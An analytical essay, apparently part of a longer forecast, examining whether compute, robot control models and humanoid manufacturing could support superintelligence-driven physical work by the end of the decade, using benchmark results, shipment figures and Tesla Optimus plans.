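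Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Fortune (2025) put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, or $47 billion per gigawatt.

At that price, the world probably cannot afford 250 million H100e by the end of 2028 without a large increase in spending. Going from 40 million to 250 million would take about 84 gigawatts of new sites, even with the newer chips, and cost nearly $4 trillion over two years, about three times the four companies' current rate of spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was already on course to exceed the cash from their operations in 2026, so they would have to borrow or raise much of the difference. However, none of the verdicts on Altman's claim would change if the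 world had only half as many chips.

### What slows construction

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. SpaceX has avoided the wait at Colossus 2 by bringing in 89 gas turbines with a capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that emissions rules will eventually limit the company to about 1.24 gigawatts from its own turbines. A temporary agreement with Mississippi lets it run turbines beyond that limit until July 2027. With another 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, the site would still be about 300 megawatts short, which SpaceX would have to cover with batteries or outside power.

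In March 2026 Altman listed turbines, transformers, memory factories and the buildings themselves as limits that people in the industry cite, and said all of them depend on skilled tradespeople (Rev transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). Memory is a particular worry because long contexts need so much of it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components (*Our latest work*).

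GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that construction times in Epoch's data range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Schedules also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft would finish Fairwater by September 2027. A year later, the forecast for the Wisconsin site was the second quarter of 2028.

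Local opposition is growing too. In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Lawsuits and protests have delayed the start of Stratos, a planned site in Utah that could eventually use nine gigawatts, more electricity than the rest of the state uses.

Companies could order more computing power, but even those most confident that superintelligence is near don't know exactly when they will need it. Amodei explained in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) why Anthropic had not bought $10 trillion of computing power for mid-2027. The industry couldn't produce that much, he said, and if the AI it was meant to run arrived a year later than expected, "You go bankrupt." If superintelligence did arrive in 2027, it would have to run in data centres already built or under construction.

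### Is hardware or capability the tighter limit?

Capability is a tighter limit than computing capacity. One existing site could run millions of copies of a model like GPT-5, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Based on token counts from software tasks, Stargate New Mexico alone, with 5.1 million H100e, could run 18 million to 180 million copies if each used as much computing as GPT-5. It could still run a million copies of a superintelligence that needed 18 to 180 times as much computing per copy.

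The first superintelligence might well need that much. It could be a very large model that thinks at length about every problem, and long contexts alone could use up most of the margin. It would also have to share chips with paying customers and with the training of its successor. OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing power for inference in 2025, and worldwide demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them.

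But such a shortage would probably not last long. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a model that costs a hundred times too much to run would become affordable in eight months to two years. A superintelligence built at the end of 2027 could therefore start with a few hundred thousand copies and plausibly reach millions before 2030, though one built in mid-2029 might not have time to do so.

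## Can robots yet do general physical work?

Robots cannot yet do general physical work. In one of the most careful tests of 2026, a humanoid robot succeeded in a little over half of its attempts at three household chores in homes it had never entered. Robots are more dependable when they repeat one job in a factory or warehouse. Data centres can already run millions of copies of today's AI models, but a copy can do physical work only if some program turns its output into reliable robot movement.

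### How a robot control model works

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one such model, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026.

Training starts with a model that already links pictures to words, in this case a version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The developers then train it on recordings of robots at work. In many of these, a person operates the robot by remote control while a computer logs the camera images, the joint positions and the movements that follow. π0.7 also learned from robots' own earlier attempts, videos people filmed from their own viewpoint, and images and text on the web.

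Training maximises the average of this quantity:

log p(a | o, C)

Here a is the next short sequence of movements, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, and C is the prompt. The model learns to give a high probability to whatever the robot did next in the recording. That would teach it to copy mistakes too, so the prompt for each recording also gives the robot's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether it made a mistake. When the finished model controls a robot, the prompt always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes.

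The model outputs 50 movement steps at a time, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, and by then the model has a new sequence ready. Slower models guide it. One breaks a task such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller tasks such as "open the fridge door", and another generates a picture of how the scene should look after each smaller task.

Helix, a control system that the Californian robot maker Figure announced in 2025, also splits control between a slow planner and a fast controller. The planner runs seven to nine times a second and the controller 200 times, according to the summary *Figure Helix*. The next version, Helix 02, added a third layer for balance and contact. Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02* describes this layer as a network of only 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second.

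According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained the balance layer entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 environments at once. Even if each ran no faster than real time, together they would produce a year of practice in under three minutes.

Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, writes out its reasoning between movements. It can control several types of robot, including a humanoid, without extra training for each.

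### What has to run on the robot

A balance controller that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond for each correction. That is too short for a signal to reach a distant data centre and return, so the controller has to run on the robot.

The model that produces the arm movements can be further away. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, during which the robot carries out movements it has already received. That leaves plenty of time for the signal to travel, though a congested network could take longer. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began a trial of a service that controls customers' robots from the company's computers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

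The largest AI models are much slower. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra could specify exact positions for a robot's gripper, but paused for seconds between movements. The model is also far too large to run on a robot. When Anthropic tested language models on simulated machines, it stopped the simulation while each model worked out its next action. Otherwise, many of the direct-control tests would have failed simply because the models reacted too slowly.

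Anthropic tested four ways for a language model to control a robot. The model can choose every small action itself, write a program that chooses the actions, give instructions to a smaller network already trained to control movement, or train a smaller network itself. The last three let a model control a robot that has to act faster than the model can respond.

A "superintelligence in a robot body" would therefore probably be a program in a data centre that many robots consult. It could plan a day's work, examine why a robot kept dropping plates, and train a better small network overnight for a thousand robots to download. But it would be too far away to help in time when a wet glass starts to slip, so the robot would be only as skilful as the small network it carries.

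### What robots have done in tests

The table shows the main results from real robots. A dash means the sources discussed below give no figure.

| System | Work | Trials | Success | Time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure Helix 2.5 (2026) | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 420 | 56% | Over five minutes for four towels | Any safety intervention counted as a failure |
| X Square WALL-OSS-1.0 (2026) | Varied tasks without training on those tasks | 312 tasks | 55% | – | – |
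| π0.7 (2026) | Folding shirts on a robot new to laundry | – | 80% | – | – |
| π0.7 (2026) | Using an air fryer | – | 5%, or 95% with help | – | Step-by-step instructions for the higher figure |
| Figure Helix (2025) | Turning parcels so a scanner can read them | – | About 95% | 4.3 seconds a parcel | – |
| Figure 02 at BMW (2025) | Placing metal parts for welding | Over 90,000 parts | – | About 50 seconds a part | – |

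A video of a robot doing something once is much weaker evidence than a success rate. In January 2026 Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). The video proves that the robot can do this at least once. If any failed action ruins the run, a robot would need to succeed at each action about 98.9% of the time to complete all 61 in half its attempts.

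Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in September was more informative. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had the robot tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set in advance. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy, or fold each towel within three minutes so that its corners nearly met. It got no credit for partial success.

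The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, and the graders did not know which version of the software they were watching, according to iFeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure called this "zero-shot", but Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* says the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. The result shows that a robot can do a chore it knows in an unfamiliar house, a much narrower ability than doing any chore the owner asks for.

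The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video (iFeng's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026)). Most people could do that in about a minute. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

The Chinese company X Square reported a very similar success rate in November for a wider range of work, including tool use and jobs that need two arms. This figure also comes from the company itself, and Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) warns against reading it as the chance that the robot would succeed at any instruction in a home or warehouse. When X Square sent cleaning robots into Chinese homes, human cleaners worked alongside them.

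Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with ten expert operators who folded shirts by remote control. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience but had never used that type of robot for the job. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, which had no laundry recordings from that robot either, succeeded 80% of the time. Matching the experts is impressive, but the robot's two simple grippers limited them too, so the test does not show how π0.7 compares with people folding shirts by hand.

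The air fryer test shows how much π0.7 still depends on guidance. Its success rate rose from 5% to 95% when a person talked it through the task (Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026)). Ai and colleagues then used such instructions to train a planner that could guide π0.7 without a person. The task may not have been very new, because the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside (The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*). Physical Intelligence concedes that with so much data, it can hardly be sure which tasks are new.

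Independent tests in unfamiliar places are rare, and one of them gave much worse results. Penn GRASP, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, found that a vision-language-action model had a success rate of zero on glass surfaces or against unfamiliar backgrounds, according to *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*. A person would barely notice the difference. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this kind of generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, harder than agility.

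Factory work avoids much of the problem because the surroundings hardly change. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. The work was useful, but it was only one job, and BMW added barriers and partitions for safety and improved its 5G coverage. Figure's *Scaling Helix* says the company's parcel-handling robots were getting closer to human speed, so they were still slower than people.

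### Language models at the controls

In the second half of 2026, general language models became surprisingly good at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every model designed for robots. Playground, which evaluates robot software commercially, measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores π0, a robot model from 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

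The best language model still fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots in a benchmark called RoboDojo. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in tokens. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach about nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the older pace. The recent pace is estimated from less than three months of data, and most of the improvement came from two models released eight days apart.

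A high rank may also depend on which tasks a benchmark contains. University researchers built *RoboDojo* (2026) to test robot models in simulation and on real machines, with tasks ranging from arranging number tiles to inserting tubes into a rack. The earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated tests because it did so well on tasks that need general knowledge. It struggled with precise movements, and Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that it could have lost first place if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that require them.

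Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine language models on a simulated humanoid and found the same uneven ability. The models wrote programs to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing tunes on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack in total, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

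The models had trouble closing the robot's fingers around things. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every time a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms. In an extra test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

Whole jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released on 28 November 2026, tests models on jobs in simulated workplaces, such as making bubble tea and working as a cashier (Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026)). None of the nine models tested could complete any of the 16 full jobs with a simulated robot body. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, with no arms or torso to get in the way, the best model completed five. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm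 trọn vẹn công* also reports that the best model completed 46 of 80 shorter tasks that started from a prepared scene. At that rate of 57.5%, a job consisting of five such tasks would succeed about 6% of the time.

These systems also benefit from software that people wrote for them. Success rates dropped sharply when researchers replaced ready-made functions, such as those for planning a grasp, with the many small steps that make them up, according to The Decoder's *ai models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

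### Why bodies may lag behind minds

A model that can add on an abacus but not load a washing machine illustrates Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that our ancestors evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

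Moravec's paradox describes a pattern but doesn't predict when robots will master physical skills. Robots have got much better at walking since 1988, for example, largely because developers learned to train them in simulation. The usual explanation for slower progress in handling objects is a shortage of training data.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would need about 87,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is close to his estimate. By comparison, when the American company Generalist AI announced its GEN-0 model in November 2025, it had an unusually large collection of robot manipulation data, totalling 270,000 hours, or about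 31 years.

An hour of reading isn't really equivalent to an hour of movement, so comparing them can't show how much data a robot needs. By LeCun's count, a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, but can already put toys in a basket. Moravec would answer that the child inherited a brain that had evolved for such tasks. Either way, today's models learn far less from each hour than a child does.

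Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he argued that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A video of somebody holding an egg, for example, doesn't show how hard they are squeezing. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although she could see it.

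Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. The evidence from 2026 counts against a strict version of that argument. A robot running π0.7 peels vegetables and makes espresso using only camera images and its joint positions, and Figure's robot improved greatly after training on videos of people. However, a robot can handle toys and towels without judging force very precisely. Figure has also added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips, which suggests that it doesn't consider cameras sufficient.

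Some of the obstacles are mechanical. Unitree's G1, the humanoid that Artificial Analysis simulated, runs for about two hours on one battery, so an eight-hour shift would take four batteries. Parts also wear out or come loose. Agility Robotics, another maker of humanoids, found that some of its older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position.

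Two-legged robots are harder to make safe because they fall over when they lose power. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Wheels largely solve the problem, except in houses with stairs.

### Can developers close the data gap?

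Developers reply that robot models now improve with more data, much as language models did. The clearest evidence is the comparison Figure made in its 30 homes. Helix 2.5, which had first trained on Index, a large collection of videos of people, succeeded 56% of the time. An otherwise identical model without that training succeeded 8.3% of the time, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also reported that performance rose predictably as it added more video.

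Figure's *Project Go-Big* had already reported that a robot could learn from human video alone to navigate cluttered rooms. Physical Intelligence found that its models got better at learning from videos of people as their robot training data became more varied. In a test on π0.7, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data reduced performance much more than removing a random fifth.

Collecting video is also much cheaper than operating robots. About 86,000 people a week record their daily activities for Figure with phones and wearable cameras, adding around 2,100 years of video every year. At that rate, Index would take 48 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years, or less than six if the rate doubled annually, but it would still lack data on touch.

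Robots at work could supply data that includes force and contact. Goldberg suggests using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then learning from what they do. 10,000 robots recording 20 hours a day would take 12 years to collect 100,000 years of data, and 100,000 robots would take a little over one year. But a fleet sorting parcels would mostly record parcels, and variety seems to matter more than volume.

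Success rates are rising but are still far too low for a robot to be dependable. For Figure's robot to go from 56% to 99% at its three chores, its odds of success would have to rise from about 1.3 to 1 to 99 to 1, which is a little over six doublings. It would get there in spring 2029 if the odds doubled every five months, or in spring 2027 if they doubled every five weeks. Both doubling rates come from Playground, which compares systems with each other and doesn't measure success in homes, so these dates are only a rough illustration. Even at 99%, a household that asked for ten chores a day would see one fail every ten days on average.

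### Would superhuman AI researchers solve it?

Some forecasters expect robot control to be solved quickly once AI can do research better than people. Thousands of automated researchers could simultaneously design better learning methods, build more accurate simulators and redesign robots' hands. They might also find a way for robots to learn from 16,000 hours of experience, as a child does.

An experiment by the group Robocurve supports part of this argument. Robocurve had GPT-6.2 Astra use robot arms to stand three bottles upright, then gave it better control tools made with OpenAI's coding agent. With the same model and arms, successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Ten attempts is a small sample, but AI can evidently already help write better robot software.

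Remote operation gives a rough idea of how much a better mind could do with existing robots. 1X's plan for remote operators to help its household robot NEO makes sense only if a person can do more with the robot than its own software can. But expert operators failed to fold about a fifth of the shirts in Physical Intelligence's test. More practice would have helped them, and a superintelligence would presumably learn faster, but at some point it would need a robot with better hands.

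The case for a quick solution assumes that physical experiments won't delay the researchers for long. This is reasonable for some experiments. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes five minutes, one robot needs 250 hours, but 100 robots need only 2.5. If the task is folding towels, a person or another robot also has to unfold them after each attempt, and the researchers have to repeat the whole test after every important change to the software.

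Having more robots doesn't help as much with testing durability. Engineers can open and close a robot hand around the clock to imitate a year of use in a few weeks, but they may miss slow damage from detergent or dust. If they redesign the hand after it breaks, they have to start the test again. Simulation can replace many trials of walking and balance, but it is less reliable for cloth, liquids and soft fingertips. Improving it requires measurements from real objects.

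Physical testing limits robotics much as the shortage of chips for experiments limits AI research, except that a better chip can't make a physical test run faster. Suppose human engineers would need six years to build a general-purpose household robot, including 18 months of tests that nobody can shorten. Researchers who did everything else instantly would still need those 18 months. If superhuman AI researchers appeared at the end of 2027, the robot could be ready by the middle of 2029. If they appeared a year later, it couldn't be ready until the middle of 2030, after the end of the decade.

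## How quickly can robots be built in large numbers?

Robot makers will probably ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. If shipments keep tripling each year, they will total about two million from 2026 to 2029, or one for every 1,800 of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Forecasters who expect far more usually assume that a superintelligent AI would design the robots and organise the factories.

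### Counting humanoids

Customers installed about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to the firm's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted at least 16,000 more in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter shipments matched the third quarter's, the 2026 total would be about 54,000.

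Among other research firms, Smart Analytics Global gives a lower total, reported by the Emirates' news agency WAM (2026). IDC gives a higher one, reported by Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The table compares the three totals for the first half of 2026, with separate columns for the two largest makers, both Chinese.

| Research firm | All humanoids | Agibot | Unitree | All other makers |
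|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

IDC's total is higher than Counterpoint's, but its figures for each of the two leading manufacturers are lower. Most of the disagreement is therefore about small manufacturers, which IDC credits with more than twice as many robots as Counterpoint does. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Estimates for 2025 also vary. Omdia's is 13,000, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026), while IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives more than 18,000.

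Companies also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Agibot's G series has a human-like upper body on wheels, and Unitree has complained for months that such machines shouldn't count, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Unitree says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots in all. The distinction matters little in a warehouse with a flat floor, and IDC expects wheeled models to grow faster than full-size legged ones.

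A robot's price and purpose are probably a better guide to how much work it can do than whether it has legs. The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier. But one Chinese model, Noetix's Bumi, costs less than $1,600, and Counterpoint says such products are designed more for conversation and movement than for completing tasks. If cheap robots like this sell well, shipments could rise sharply without adding much to the world's supply of labour.

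### Performers, guides and trainees

Most of the robots shipped so far perform for audiences or help train other robots. In the first half of 2026, 33.6% went to entertainment and 27% to research and recording training data, according to the Counterpoint figures in El Diario Web. Another 19% guided or served visitors. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%. Together they took about 3,900 robots in six months. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new conventional industrial robots in 2024.

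Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) presents this as evidence that robots are moving into workplaces. But the figure may only reflect a broad definition of commercial use, which would include renting out robots to dance. Counterpoint's figures also reach about 70% when entertainment and visitor services are counted with manufacturing and logistics.

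Visitor services produced most of the growth in the third quarter. Agibot should have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, raised its share of shipments from 4.4% to 19.8%, helped by new lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. Those shares imply that UBTECH supplied more than half of the increase in shipments over the average of the first two quarters, while Agibot's shipments were flat or slightly down.

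According to IT之家, Counterpoint still regarded the use of robots in factories and warehouses as proof of concept and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. In January 2026 the firm had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. That would be a rise from about 18%.

### Tesla's million-a-year line

Tesla has by far the largest target. In its shareholder update of 21 October 2026, it announced that its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, had begun to produce Optimus robots. It called them "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), adds that the manufacturing process is suitable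 for a commercial product. Tesla doesn't say in the update how many robots the lines have produced, as Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) points out.

Musk wants to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. He told analysts that reaching this rate would probably take at least a year and perhaps slightly longer, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Elektroautos* (2026), so the target leaves only about two months to spare. Tesla has missed earlier targets for Optimus, but it met the most recent one, set in its second-quarter update, which was to start production at Fremont later in the year.

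Outside companies might receive their first robots around the end of 2027, for dangerous or repetitive jobs. At the annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot in large numbers by roughly the fourth quarter of 2027 (MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026)). Tesla has not announced a price or a specific date for the first deliveries, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*.

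Tesla plans to send 10,000 to 20,000 of its first robots not to customers but to an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and record data. Building that many would take a week at most at the full production rate, but could take months early in the expansion.

Tesla's engineers are still changing parts of Optimus. Its hands are the hardest part to design, and the robot breaks down too often to work unsupervised for long. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) also mentions limits on the supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets and says Tesla has yet to get about 10,000 components and production parts working smoothly together.

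Tesla's experience with cars suggests how long it might take to build robots in large numbers. Tesla delivered its first Model 3 cars in July 2017 and reached production of 5,000 a week at the end of June 2018. It first built a million vehicles of all kinds in one year in 2022. With Optimus, it hopes to go from the first production-quality robots to four times the Model 3's 2018 rate in about 14 months.

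### If growth continues

In the table below, the first column of figures assumes that shipments start at 50,000 in 2026 and triple every year. The other two assume steady growth towards the 2030 forecasts from Smart Analytics Global (500,000) and IDC (750,000). Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026. The IDC column starts from 50,000, which assumes that shipments in the second half of 2026 match those in the first.

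| Year | Tripling | Smart Analytics Global | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 150,000 | 102,000 | 98,000 |
| 2028 | 450,000 | 173,000 | 194,000 |
| 2029 | 1,350,000 | 294,000 | 381,000 |
| Total, 2026–2029 | 2,000,000 | 629,000 | 723,000 |

Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies growth of about 70% a year and IDC's about 97%, so both firms expect growth to slow from its current pace. On either path, fewer than a million humanoids would exist at the end of 2029. The claim about robot numbers requires one million in paid general work, so it would fail even if every robot had a job. If production tripled every year instead, about half of the robots built would need such jobs for the claim to hold.

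Even if each robot worked around the clock and did as much as three people, two million of them would replace only six million workers, or about one in 600 worldwide. A lack of money is unlikely to prevent production on this scale, because 1.35 million robots at $30,000 each would cost about $40 billion, a tenth of what four technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025.

Market forecasters have been too cautious so far. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast shipments of 38,000 in 2030, a level the industry passed in the first nine months of 2026. IDC raised its 2030 forecast from 510,000 to 750,000 between April and September. Morgan Stanley expects shipments of 446,000 in 2030 from China's market alone, excluding prototypes and robots that companies keep for their own use (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026).

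But tripling every year is hard to keep up. According to the International Energy Agency, sales of electric cars grew from about 50,000 in 2011 to roughly 320,000 in 2014. Tripling every year would have taken them to 1.35 million in 2014, a level they did not pass until 2018, even though carmakers already knew how to make most of the car and buyers already had a use for one. The current demand for humanoids may also run out, since there are only so many exhibitions and training centres. Sustained tripling would probably require factories and warehouses to start buying in large numbers by about 2028.

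If Tesla reaches Musk's target of 20,000 robots a week on time, it will build more robots in 2028 than IDC expects from the whole world in 2030. If its output instead rose steadily from zero at the end of 2027 to 20,000 a week at the end of 2029, Tesla would build about a million robots in those two years.

### The case for much faster growth

In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI designs new robots in early 2028, and the company that owns it buys car factories to build them. The scenario assumes American factories make about a million cars a month and estimates that converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. It then projects a million robots a month by mid-2028, including vehicles and construction machines as well as humanoids. If output stayed at that level until the end of 2029, the factories would build 18 million robots, about one for every 200 workers in the world.

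People who expect such rapid expansion often point to the Second World War. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to tanks, engines and aircraft. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, and by 1944 it was finishing about one bomber an hour. American aircraft production rose roughly fivefold between 1941 and 1944, and the aircraft also got bigger.

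Those factories took about three years to reach peak output, even though the government would buy everything they made and their bomber designs were already flying. At the same speed, a conversion that began at the start of 2028 would reach peak output around the end of 2030, so the *AI 2027* forecast holds only if superintelligence makes the process several times faster.

Benjamin Todd's essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) also uses the car industry as a guide to how many robots the world could make. The world produces about 90 million cars a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh as much as 1.9 billion robots of 70 kilograms. That figure is a useful upper limit, but much of a car's weight is in large metal panels and castings, while a humanoid consists largely of small motors, gears and sensors.

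Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the most ambitious argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought. First, AI would direct human workers, giving them expert instructions at every step, and might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots would replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories and power supplies they need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, this system could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

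Robots building more robots would create a feedback loop like the one in AI research, except that each round needs metal, energy and factory space. If a set of robots and factories can build another set of the same size in a year, the total doubles every year for as long as materials last. Ordinary economies grow far more slowly, partly because the human population cannot double in a year.

Doubling once a year is slower than the growth in humanoid shipments in 2026. But a small industry can triple because it draws workers, parts and electricity from a much larger economy, whereas Davidson and Hadshar describe growth that could continue after robots had become too numerous for that economy to support. Starting from two million robots at the end of 2029, yearly doubling would take about 11 years to produce one robot per worker. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, reaching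 that number would take about four and a half years, so even the faster growth would happen mainly in the 2030s.

### Parts, machines and magnets

A converted car factory can supply floor space, electricity and experienced staff, but most of its machines are of little use for making robot joints. Each joint needs an actuator, which combines a motor with gears or a screw and usually a sensor. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had 28 actuators, not counting those in its hands, so building a million robots of that design a year would take 28 million actuators for the bodies alone.

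On Tesla's second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Musk said that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself (AllMind). For electric cars, it could at least buy wheels, mirrors and glass from existing suppliers. In September, Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components for Optimus.

Suppliers need more machine tools before they can expand. Some actuators use roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push and need very precise grinding. If a robot has ten such screws and each takes an hour to grind, making a million robots a year would take ten million hours of grinding, or about 1,400 machines each running 7,000 hours a year. Making a million robots a month would take about 17,000 machines. Makers of precision grinders usually build them to order over many months, and they would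 have to enlarge their own factories to fill an order that size.

A superintelligence might avoid some of this by designing an actuator that existing machines could make, though engineers would still have to test it for wear.

The supply of magnets is more of a political problem than a material shortage, at least at first. The small, powerful motors in robots generally use rare-earth magnets. Most of these magnets come from China, which began requiring export licences for several rare earths and related magnets in April 2025. At three kilograms per robot, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes of magnets, and the world produces more than 200,000 tonnes a year. A billion robots would need up to 15 years of current production. Motors without rare earths exist, but they tend to be heavier for the same force, which is a serious drawback in a hand or forearm.

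Preparing factory buildings may take the least time. Tesla cleared its old car lines from the Fremont factory in 46 days and was making robots on the new line by October, but it expects to need at least another year to reach full speed. Its much larger robot factory in Texas, where Musk eventually aims to make 10 million robots a year, was still a steel frame that month.

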